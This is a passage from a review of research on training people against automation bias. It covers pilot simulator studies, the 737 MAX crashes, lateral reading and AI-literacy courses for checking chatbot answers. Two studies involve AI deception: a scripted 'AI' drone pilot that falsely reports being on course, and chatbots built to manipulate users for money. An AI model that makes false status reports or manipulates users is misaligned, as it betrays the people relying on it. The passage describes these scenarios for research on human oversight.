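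Cost is part of the reason. The Advanced Qualification Program lets US airlines design their own courses, and so shorten training, as long as pilots meet set standards by the end. In *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, Petitt (2018) argues that an airline that measures safety by the absence of accidents will never have figures showing that its training needs to improve.

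When an instructor announces an engine failure, the pilot practices carrying out the right procedure but doesn't practice noticing the problem, working out what it is or choosing between procedures. Airlines can't solve this by adding more drills, because advanced aircraft can get into too many states for checklists to cover, as Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*.

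### Noticing, taking over and flying by hand

Suppose an airspeed indicator starts to read too low and the autopilot relies on it. The pilot first has to notice that the indicated speed doesn't fit the aircraft's pitch, climb rate and speed over the ground. The pilot then has to decide whether to disconnect the autopilot, switch it to a mode that doesn't use airspeed, or leave it alone. If the pilot disconnects it, someone has to fly the aircraft by hand without a reliable speed reading.

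Automation bias mainly affects the first two steps. A pilot who flies very well by hand may never take over because the autopilot seems to be working, and a pilot who notices the fault at once may still lose control after taking over. A course can improve one of these skills without improving the others, so it matters which ones a study measured.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In a study published in 2013, the psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how 18 active Boeing 747 pilots handled a stall, wind shear and an engine failure in a realistic simulator. When the emergencies looked as they did in training, all 18 pilots responded correctly to each one. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*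 (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that surprised pilots also responded more slowly.

This suggests that a perfect score on a standard check is weak evidence of how a pilot would handle the same problem on an ordinary flight. But the unfamiliar versions may simply have been harder, and Landman and colleagues (2017) note that the experiment's report includes no check of whether the pilots were surprised. In their own experiment, which included such a check, twenty airline pilots practised stall recovery in predictable exercises and then recovered from one stall they expected and one they didn't. They had significantly more trouble following the recommended recovery steps when the stall was a surprise.

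Both experiments found a weakness in pilots who had practised in the usual way. Neither compared different kinds of training, so they don't show whether another kind of practice would correct it.

### Practice without knowing what will fail

Landman and colleagues tested an alternative in 2018 with 20 airline pilots, split into two groups of ten. The pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them. If one engine fails, the thrust from the other turns and rolls the aircraft to one side. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the ailerons (the wing surfaces that control roll), but only above about 80 knots. Below that speed, the pilot has to reduce power on the good engine or lose control.

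Both groups spent about half an hour flying 14 short exercises with engine and rudder failures. The instructor told the predictable group what would fail, and these pilots repeated the same versions several times. The other group knew only that something would go wrong. Its exercises alternated between kinds of failure and varied in timing, wind and affected engine. After the first of each pair of exercises, the instructor explained to this group what had failed and how to respond.

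In the main test, one engine gradually lost power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised these failures only separately and without a landing. An earlier test used a false airspeed reading, which was unrelated to the practice.

| Result | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
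| Time to name the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Time to name the rudder failure | 11 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Time to name the false airspeed reading | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |

The difference in landings is unusually large and unlikely to be due to chance (exact test, p = 0.005). But with ten pilots in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 27 to 86 percentage points. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse.

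The training helped pilots fly the aircraft, but none of the differences in how quickly they named a failure was statistically significant. The comparison for the rudder failure includes only the 12 pilots who named it correctly. The pilots also flew by hand throughout, so they had no autopilot to trust or take over from.

The false airspeed reading is the closest of these tests to automation bias, because pilots had to check one instrument against others. They took about two minutes on average to name the fault. Unpredictable practice may have helped a little, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster. Landman and colleagues included this test to check that the groups didn't differ in how they handled surprises in general, and expected no difference. The unpredictable practice seems to have taught pilots how the aircraft behaves with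 uneven thrust rather than a general habit of questioning instruments.

Two exercises on the same subject can have different effects. Landman and colleagues (2023) gave two groups of 20 airline pilots different stall exercises. One group deliberately flew past the warnings into a stall before recovering, while the other started from a paused situation and recovered at once. In a later surprise test, the first group lowered the nose less decisively and felt more time pressure. Practising by ignoring an alarm for a while may teach pilots to respond to it less firmly.

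### Failures of the autopilot

Pilots call it an automation surprise when the automation does something they didn't expect and don't understand. Dutch airline pilots reported an average of about three a year in a survey by de Boer and Hurts. In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training*, van Leeuwen (2020) tested whether unannounced practice prepares pilots for such surprises.

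Twenty private pilots learned to use a modern autopilot in a simulated light aircraft. Ten practised diagnosing its failures without advance notice, while the other ten practised the same scenarios with notice. Both groups then faced practised and new failures. The pilots who had trained without notice responded somewhat faster to the new failures and kept the highest available level of automation for longer. The other group did somewhat better on the practised failures.

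These differences were medium-sized (about half a standard deviation) but not statistically significant. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect that size. It would have needed about 64 pilots in each group for an 80 per cent chance.

If the pattern is real, an airline that chose its training by the results of its standard checks could choose the worse course. A check that repeats the practised failures would favour announced practice, even though pilots who had trained without notice would be better prepared for anything new.

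Pilots also score higher on Van Leeuwen's measure when they keep using the parts of the autopilot that still work. Disconnecting everything at the first sign of trouble adds to the pilot's workload and can be a form of underreliance, so a course shouldn't treat manual takeover as the correct response to every failure.

Diagnosing an automation failure can be harder than flying without the automation. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) put ten two-pilot Airbus A330 crews on a simulated Atlantic crossing. The aircraft was leaking 1.5 kilograms of fuel a second, but faults in the automatic fuel system made the leak hard to recognise. The crews had to find it and decide what to do while they could still reach a diversion airport. Crews who knew the system and its procedures well, and trusted the automation appropriately,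 tended to do better. This supports teaching pilots how the automation works, but the experiment had no training group, and the knowledgeable crews may have been better in other ways.

A trainer also has to decide which failures to simulate. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, divide automation failures into four classes:

- A basic failure is a broken part, such as a sensor that sends a wrong value.
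- In a design-induced failure, the automation works as programmed, but in a situation that its designers didn't foresee.
- A coordination failure happens when pilots can't tell what the automation is doing or why, for example because it uses information that they can't see.
- In a systemic failure, several automatic functions interfere with one another or compete for the pilots' attention.

One accident can involve several failures. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which was meant to lower the nose if the aircraft came close to a stall. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, so MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise this as runaway trim, a known fault, and use the checklist for it. But the sensor fault had also set off many other alarms, so the pilots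 were already trying to diagnose several problems when MCAS activated.

Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person who could see the sensor's signal would have concluded it was false, because the aircraft was climbing and accelerating normally. The pilots' instruments didn't show the signal. An announced runaway-trim exercise would have taught pilots the correct checklist without making them pick out the fault among the alarms. Van Paassen and colleagues intend their classes mainly for designers, but a trainer could use them to avoid building every exercise around a single broken part. They don't test whether pilots trained this way do better.

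### Thirty teams and a drone

In the experiments described so far, pilots dealt with the failure of a machine they were operating. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, studied teams in which the machine appeared to be a teammate. Thirty three-member teams each flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. One participant planned the route and another took the photographs. Both believed that the third member, the pilot, was a computer program, but the pilot was an experimenter in another room following a script. Team members communicated by text chat.

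The researchers assigned ten teams to each kind of training, which consisted of half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission:

- The control group learned the controls, the roles and the basic steps for photographing a target.
- In coordination training, the slides also encouraged participants to share essential information. During practice, the pilot set an example by sending information earlier and asking for anything missing after 20 seconds instead of 60.
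- In trust-calibration training, participants learned that the pilot was "still in development", made mistakes and sometimes needed to receive a message more than once. During practice it was slow to reply, and a researcher told them to send the message again because it might be malfunctioning.

All the teams then flew five 40-minute missions, with failures beginning in the second. Some were equipment failures, such as a blank display or a broken communication link, which Johnson and colleagues call automation failures. Others, which they call autonomy failures, were mistakes by the supposed program. Twice it misunderstood messages, and once hijackers took it over and flew the drone towards an enemy location while reporting that the drone was on course. A team overcame a failure if it solved the problem and took a good photograph within a time limit, usually seven minutes.

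Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and trust-calibration training to help with the pilot's mistakes. Neither prediction was right.

| Measure | Coordination training compared with control | Trust-calibration training compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's mistakes | Better (p = 0.024) | No improvement found |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No difference found | No difference found |
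| Photographing targets efficiently | Better (p = 0.007) | No significant difference |
| Agreeing with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.002) |

Coordination training therefore helped most, although it didn't cover the pilot's weaknesses. Teams with this training also offered more information without being asked, which probably helped when the pilot misunderstood them. But the evidence isn't strong. Each group had only 30 chances to overcome the pilot's mistakes, three for each team. Each team also photographed dozens of targets, and the analysis of the photographs seems to count each target as a separate observation, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

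Trust in the pilot stayed about the same from the first mission to the last in the trust-calibration group, while it fell in the other teams. But a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill showed no significant difference. The experiment also didn't measure whether the teams' trust was well calibrated. Steady trust may not be, since some loss of trust seems reasonable after a pilot has misunderstood orders and flown towards the enemy.

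One reason the warning didn't improve performance may be that participants couldn't act on it. Only the pilot could steer the drone, so those who doubted it could only keep sending messages or give up. Johnson and colleagues suggest calibrated trust might matter more where people have an alternative to relying on the machine.

The hijacking is the failure most relevant to automation bias, because the team had to notice that the pilot's reports didn't match the drone's course. But the main comparison combines it with the two misunderstandings, which the pilot made fairly obvious by asking again for the same information or using the wrong settings. A team could therefore do well on this measure by communicating persistently, without getting better at spotting false reports.

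### How well manual flying skills last

Pilots who rarely fly by hand may lose some of the skills they need when automation fails. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even though they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

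Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Staying engaged may preserve the skills, but pilots who are better at such tasks may also find it easier to stay engaged. The experiment tested skills built up over a career, so it can't show how long the benefit of a particular course lasts.

It suggests that noticing a failure is a more fragile skill than handling the controls. The table below shows which of the three skills each experiment measured.

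| Experiment | Noticing the failure | Deciding whether to take over | Flying by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013 | Combined with the response | Not measured separately | Combined with the response |
| Landman and colleagues, 2018 | Time to name the fault | Not measured | Landings and use of throttle |
| van Leeuwen | Speed of response | Level of automation kept | Not the main measure |
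| Johnson and colleagues | Combined with solving the problem | Participants couldn't take over | Participants didn't fly |
| Casner and colleagues, 2014 | Recognising failed instruments | Not measured | Instrument scanning and control |

The only clear benefit of training for pilots in this table is the better hand-flying that Landman and colleagues found. The experiment that came closest to measuring the decision to take over was too small to give a clear answer. Explaining automation bias to professional crews didn't measurably help them catch the automation's errors.

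### What regulators ask for

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gave similar advice the same year. Petitt notes that pilots still get few chances to fly by hand. An FAA advisory circular from 2022 covers manual flying together with managing the automation and monitoring the flight path. Airlines aren't legally bound to follow this guidance.

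Some simulator training is compulsory. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to recover from full stalls and other upsets, and to fly by hand both without reliable airspeed readings and during departures and arrivals. European airlines have had to include upset training since 2016. Since 2021, they have been allowed to replace traditional checks with evidence-based training, which assesses broader skills, such as problem-solving, across varied scenarios.

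Hand-flying on ordinary flights could improve more than pilots' control of the aircraft, because they also have to think about where they are and what comes next. But they usually choose to disconnect the autopilot while everything is working, so they don't practise noticing when it is wrong. To reduce automation bias, an airline would also need to train pilots with unannounced failures in which the autopilot is on and looks normal at first.

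### From the simulator to the airline

None of these experiments followed pilots from training into their regular passenger or cargo flights. Landman and colleagues tested their pilots soon after half an hour of practice and acknowledge that their results give no insight into long-term effects. Johnson and colleagues describe the effects of their training as lasting, but the whole experiment took about seven hours.

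Accident figures can't fill this gap, because accidents are too rare to show whether one airline's course works better than another's. Automation surprises are more common, but counting pilots' reports of them would be misleading. Pilots report only the surprises they notice, so a course that made them more observant could increase reports, and the count would leave out the most dangerous failures, which pilots don't notice.

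Recurrent training offers a more practical way to test pilots after months of normal flying. In *Startle Effect Management*, a study for EASA, Field, Boland and colleagues (2018) tried out a technique for managing startle with 40 airline pilots during a recurrent-training slot. In a similar slot, an airline could randomly assign crews to announced or unannounced autopilot failures, then give every crew an unfamiliar failure at its next visit. Instructors would need to record when each crew first questioned the automation, what it decided to do and how well it flew afterwards, because a successful landing alone wouldn't show which skill had lasted.

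## Teaching people to check chatbot answers

In the Berlin simulation, students could check the aid's diagnosis against readings on the same screen. People who use a chatbot usually have to look for the evidence elsewhere. Some schools already teach students to do this for websites through lateral reading, which means leaving a site to find out what independent sources have published about it, usually in new browser tabs. The alternative, vertical reading, means staying on the page and judging it by its design, web address or tone.

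The method comes from professional fact-checkers. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) describes earlier Stanford research in which historians and undergraduates fell for suspect websites far more easily than fact-checkers, who left each site to look up who was behind it.

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, includes a lesson plan that contrasts the two ways of reading. The teacher first stays on the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, a British charity. Its dot-com address, plain design and prominent requests for money might make pupils suspicious. Pupils then search for the charity and learn that GiveWell, which rates charities, considers it highly cost-effective. The next example is a health post by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. A search shows that the US Food and Drug Administration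 has warned him three times about illegal claims for his products. Appearances can make a good source look suspect or a bad one look trustworthy, so lateral reading can help with underreliance as well as overreliance.

### When the text has no author

Pupils who read laterally about a website ask who runs it, what those people know about the subject and what they might gain. These questions are less useful for a chatbot's answer, because no person wrote it. Knowing which company built the model doesn't help much either. The same model can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so the reader has to trace individual claims.

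A citation gives the reader somewhere to start, but it can be misleading in several ways.

| Problem with the citation | How to find out |
|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | Search for its title and authors |
| The source exists but doesn't support the claim | Open it and find the relevant passage |
| The source supports the claim but is unreliable | Read laterally about whoever published it |

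The lawyers mentioned earlier, who filed six made-up citations, would have found the problem by searching for the cases. An unreliable source is harder to recognise than a made-up one. Andrews gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit whose science improves health but is backed by giant food corporations. A chatbot could quote such an organisation accurately and still mislead the reader.

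Asking a chatbot for sources is still worthwhile. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people trust an AI's suggestions more, whether or not the suggestions were right. Sources helped people accept the right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check, because both may rely on the same pages. The second may also be wrong when the first was right. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested several tools on ten claims. Perplexity, an AI search engine, rated a viral hoax true, while ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode correctly rejected it. In another answer, Perplexity opened by calling a claim "mostly true" and gave the correct verdict further down.

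### Checking one answer

Suppose a training manager asks a chatbot whether a written warning is enough to protect staff from an AI tool's errors, and gets this invented answer: "Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s. Vicente and Matute (2026) showed that a warning halves the errors people make when an AI is wrong. The effect lasts for months. A short written warning is therefore enough."

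1. She splits the answer into claims. There are four, one in each sentence.
2. She chooses the claims that matter. It makes no difference to her decision when the research began. The last claim depends on the two before it, so she checks those two.
3. She opens the cited source. The paper exists, but warnings roughly halved errors in only two of its three experiments. The tests came soon after the warnings, so the paper doesn't support the claim about months either.
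4. She looks for an independent source. Skitka's experiment with students found a smaller benefit, and the later study of professional flight crews found none.
5. She decides. Warnings sometimes help, but she has found no evidence that the effect lasts for months or that a warning is enough by itself. She keeps the warning and looks for something to add to it.

If the manager had only confirmed that the paper existed, she would probably have accepted the whole answer. A disclaimer under the answer would have reminded her to check it, but would not have shown her how. The procedure adapts lateral reading to chatbots, and none of the trials described below tested all of it.

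### Teaching lateral reading in schools

Wineburg and colleagues tested their lessons in high schools in Lincoln, Nebraska. They had tried an earlier version with 441 pupils elsewhere and concluded that they should teach fewer strategies more thoroughly. One of the researchers recalls in Civil Beat's *Fact Checking 101* (2025) that they narrowed the programme to essential skills such as lateral reading.

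In the main study, Wineburg and colleagues had teachers give six lessons to 271 of their usual pupils, while another 228 pupils took the ordinary government course. The tests before and after used the same questions about different material. In one task, pupils had to judge a website about climate change that fossil fuel companies paid for, and the second test used a different website with the same kind of sponsor.

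Pupils who took the lessons doubled their scores but still earned only half the possible points. Andrews calls the study a randomised experiment, but its abstract describes a matched comparison, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The test also covered skills besides lateral reading, such as spotting a conflict of interest or recognising that an anonymous photograph proved nothing.

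*Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, reports a study, with a delayed test, of 2,278 pupils who took a Canadian course called CTRL-F. Before the course, pupils said they preferred some lateral reading strategies but rarely used them. In classes with a matched comparison group, pupils who took the course used lateral reading more afterwards than those who didn't.

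*The Evidence*, published by CIVIX, the organisation behind the course, reports that pupils read laterally 11 per cent of the time before the course and 59 per cent of the time a week after it. Their use of lateral reading had not declined six weeks after the course, but only 994 pupils took that delayed test, and their teachers may have been keener than the others.

Lateral reading can also be taught online. In *Lateral reading* (2021), 3 of 87 college students read laterally before an online course, and 67 did so afterwards. The same students took the test both times, but practice alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

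All these students knew they had to evaluate a source. People using a chatbot are usually trying to do something else, such as write an essay or plan a trip, and they have to remember to check its answers. The classroom studies show that people can learn the method, but not that they will use it when nobody asks them to.

### AI-literacy courses

AI literacy is the ability to use AI systems, judge their output, and understand how they work and fail. Courses for schools and the public often try to teach it, but many evaluations rely only on people's own reports of how much they learned. Knowledge of AI may not be enough, since the physicians in Lahore still followed wrong advice after a 20-hour course. A few recent trials have measured what people do.

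The simplest kind of course is a text to read. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to one of two texts. One took about four minutes to read and explained how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it well. The other was only a short general introduction. The pupils then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

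Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 49 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56 per cent in the other group, but this difference was not significant. They accepted significantly fewer of the right ones, 63 per cent compared with 81 per cent. Calculated from these averages, the index of discrimination, d′, was about 0.37 for the taught pupils and 0.73 for the others. The text seems to have made pupils more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although they felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

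With so few pupils, the harm is uncertain. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Underreliance can be a problem among students. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations from quizzes at an American university in autumn 2023, when ChatGPT was still new to many students. The students ignored ChatGPT's correct advice more often than they followed its wrong advice.

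*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active tutorial with 274 American adults. Half played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated example answers, chose the better of two responses, and learned how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. The other half watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no good cause, or promoted a particular hotel.

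The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent (95 per cent interval 4 to 65). For example, if half of the people who watched the video had been persuaded, about 37 per cent of those who took the tutorial would have been. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so a loss of trust doesn't explain the difference.

Resisting persuasion differs from catching errors, though. Someone persuaded to give money to a real charity or book a hotel that suits them hasn't made a mistake. Fan and colleagues point out that, among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the manipulative chatbot. They may have distinguished between the two, but the averages leave out everyone who refused to pay. The test also followed the tutorial in the same session.

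### A two-hour workshop

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. Seventy-six had attended a two-hour workshop and 40 had not. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong or incomplete. Pupils discussed common faults in these answers, then practised in small groups. Each group got a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it and judged the answer. If the answer wasn't good enough, the group revised the prompt or continued the conversation.

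Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which they could use or replace. Three of the prompts left out important information, but the researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

| Result | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
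| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for good prompts. Pupils from the workshop also distinguished more clearly between answers to good and poor prompts when they judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct. The practice exercises had not involved the science problems, so pupils applied what they had learned to new material.

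It is less clear whether the workshop pupils got better at recognising poor prompts. Their d′, a measure of how well they accepted good prompts and rejected poor ones, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other pupils, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed. Pupils without the workshop did worse when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept it, so telling pupils to distrust every suggestion could backfire.

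The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not individual pupils at random. They didn't measure science ability beforehand, and their main statistical tests treated pupils in the same class as independent, which can make results look more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Both groups included only pupils who took the test, but workshop pupils had to turn up twice, so they may have been somewhat more diligent. The comparison of follow-up questions has a further weakness because it covers only pupils who had accepted a poor prompt, and the workshop affected which pupils did so.

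Clerc and colleagues' workshop taught pupils to manage a conversation with a chatbot, which is useful, but the researchers deliberately left out checking facts against outside sources. A follow-up question can turn a vague answer into a complete one, but it provides no independent evidence that the answer is true.

A trial could teach verification by combining this workshop with the lessons on lateral reading. Pupils would get chatbot answers containing both true and false claims and could use the web freely. The researchers would record which claims pupils looked up, which sources they opened, and how many true and false claims they accepted. A comparison group could spend the same time learning how chatbots work, to show whether teaching the checking procedure helps more than that.

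### Letting an AI do the checking

A chatbot can also check claims for people and explain its reasons. If people learned from its example, using it would be a form of training. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn this way over four weeks with 67 adults in the United States and Britain (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*).

The participants had three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, they judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer. They then judged the same items again, followed by new ones alone. Their accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher after the discussions than before.

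The improvement didn't carry over to unaided judgments. At the start of the last session, before using the chatbot, participants were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first. That fall was not significant, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so any improvement was probably small. On the new items that followed each discussion, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. This fall was significant and came almost entirely from the fake news items.

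Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation. The evidence for damage is weaker than the evidence that people didn't learn, because no comparison group judged the same items without ever using the chatbot. Boredom or harder items in the last session could explain part of the fall. The researchers had also removed the six items the chatbot got wrong in testing, so the study doesn't show whether people would have caught its errors.

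Churina and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger experiment with comparison groups. One group read an AI's verdicts on a set of claims, with sources, another explored the evidence with the AI's help, and a third read unrelated news. The researchers later added a fourth group, which checked the claims using their usual websites and tools.

| Activity | Accuracy straight afterwards | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
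|---|---|---|
| Reading unrelated news | 59% | 61% |
| Reading an AI's verdict | 84% | 61% |
| Exploring evidence with an AI | 84% | 59% |
| Searching for themselves | 73% | 77% |

When tested without the AI after ten days, the people it had helped did no better on new claims than people who had only read the news. People who had searched for themselves did much better. This fits research on learning that finds people remember more when they produce an answer than when they read it.

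The advantage of searching is less certain than it appears in the table. The fourth group joined later, so its members weren't randomly assigned, and only 46 per cent of them came back, compared with 67 to 75 per cent in the other groups. People who are good at such tasks may have been more likely to return. Churina and colleagues report that the group stayed ahead even after a pessimistic adjustment for this. Oddly, people also did slightly better without help than they had while searching. Some of them may have looked up the new claims anyway, which would point to a habit of checking rather than better unaided judgment.

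The safer conclusion is that trainees in a course should check answers themselves. After demonstrating how to trace a chatbot's citation, an instructor should give everyone a different answer to check alone.

### Poor sources, wasted effort and false confidence

Aslett and others (2024) found that looking up a false claim online can increase belief in it. Churina and colleagues, who cite that work, found that searching helped in their own experiment, perhaps because professional fact-checkers had already reviewed nearly all the claims. People who check a chatbot's answer about a local business or a new product may not find sources of that quality.

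This is a reason to teach people how to search, not just tell them to. In the Stanford lessons, pupils learned to scan the whole page of results before clicking, because the top results can be unreliable. They also learned to ignore poor sites instead of reading them closely. Chatbot users should do the same. They should also avoid searching only for the exact words of a doubtful claim, because that may lead them to pages that repeat it.

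Checking also takes time. Churina and colleagues interviewed eight people who had tried to verify a claim without their system, and many had given up within five minutes. The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile also applies to chatbots. If a claim has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and a five-minute search would catch nine errors in ten, the search saves time on average only when acting on a wrong claim would lose the user more than about four and a half hours. Looking up every sentence of a reliable chatbot's answer would therefore waste time, but a single decisive claim about a medicine or a contract can easily be worth checking.

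Many people already check selectively. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 per cent of participants said they always verified what a chatbot told them, 51 per cent said it depended on the situation and 11 per cent said they never did. One participant checked more when a mistake would matter, when they knew little about the subject, or when the answer seemed illogical. The first two are good reasons to check, but waiting for an answer to seem illogical is riskier because an invented fact may look ordinary. These findings are also self-reported, and people may check less often than they think.

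A last objection is that learning about AI might make people more confident without making them more accurate. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than others did. This doesn't show that teaching causes overconfidence, because people who already know a lot about AI differ from those who have just taken a course. In the Estonian experiment, pupils who read the longer text were no more confident in their answers than the other group.

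Self-ratings are a poor test of whether a course worked. Clerc and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.01) between pupils' self-ratings on a questionnaire about AI and their scores on the science problems. A better final exercise would have trainees check a chatbot answer containing one invented citation, one misdescribed source and several true claims, without telling them how many errors there were.

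## How long the effects last and why they fade

Most experiments on training against automation bias start and finish on the same day. De Jong notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) that the same is true of most research on prompts that ask people to reflect before accepting an AI's answer.

Training against other biases has been tested after longer delays. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested people two or three months after a game or video about common errors of judgment. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), business students who had played one of these games later took a disguised test. The longest delay is 16 months, in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026), which studied a university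 class. Other research measures how long practical skills last. One study, *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000), retested operators of a simulated life-support system after eight months.

| Delay | Study | What people had learned from | Tested with an aid that could mislead them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | Skitka | Explanation of automation bias | Yes | A third fewer commission errors |
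| Same session | Vicente and Matute | General warning about AI errors | Yes | About 9 percentage points fewer errors |
| Two hours | Manzey and colleagues | One early failure | Yes | Opened 97% of necessary readings, against 92% |
| Two days | Clerc and colleagues | School workshop on chatbots | Yes | Accepted 52% of poor prompts, against 67% |
| One week | Process-control experiment, 2016 | Practice with missed faults | Yes | Still very prone to follow wrong diagnoses |
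| One week | Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues | Comparing similar diseases | No | Scored 0.40 on misleading cases, against 0.24 |
| Over three weeks | Sherbino and colleagues | Seminar on bias | No | No measurable benefit |
| Six weeks | CIVIX | Course on lateral reading | No | No decline since the one-week test |
| About seven weeks | Sellier and colleagues | Game about bias | No | 63% chose the worse option, against 72% |
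| 8 and 12 weeks | Morewedge and colleagues | Games about bias | No | Kept about three quarters of the improvement |
| Eight months | Sauer and colleagues, 2000 | Extensive simulator training | No | No general decline |
| 16 months | Bishop and colleagues | Semester-long class | No | Still better on four of five rules |

Only two of these studies tested people with a fallible aid more than a day after training, and neither waited longer than a week. They also tested people only once after the training, so they can't show whether an effect was fading. To measure retention, researchers have to test people soon after the training and again later:

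retention = effect after the delay ÷ effect straight after the training

The trainings and tests in the table differ too much for their results to give a single rate of decay. For example, a semester-long class still had an effect after 16 months, while a 90-minute seminar had none after three weeks.

### What people keep after two or three months

Morewedge and colleagues ran two experiments in which people either played a game for about an hour or watched a half-hour video. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out three biases. After each level, they saw how biased their choices had been, learned ways to avoid the bias and did practice problems. The second game and video covered three other biases.

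Participants took equivalent tests before the training, straight after it, and eight or twelve weeks later. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages. "Knowledge" means the ability to recognise the biases and tell them apart.

| Training | Delay | Less bias straight after | Less bias after the delay | Share of this improvement kept | Share of gain in knowledge kept |
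|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 8 weeks | 46% | 35% | 75% | 54% |
| First video | 8 weeks | 19% | 20% | All of it | 45% |
| Second game | 12 weeks | 32% | 24% | 74% | 54% |
| Second video | 12 weeks | 26% | 19% | 75% | 37% |

People lost about half or more of their new knowledge but kept most of the improvement in their judgment. The videos were better than the games at teaching people to recognise biases, but immediately after the training, the games had reduced bias more. A quiz on the definition of automation bias would therefore be a poor test of whether a course still works.

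The effect faded faster than average for confirmation bias, the bias most relevant here. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, much as a person might look only for signs that an aid is right. The first game reduced it by 1.09 standard deviations right after training but by only 0.58 after eight weeks.

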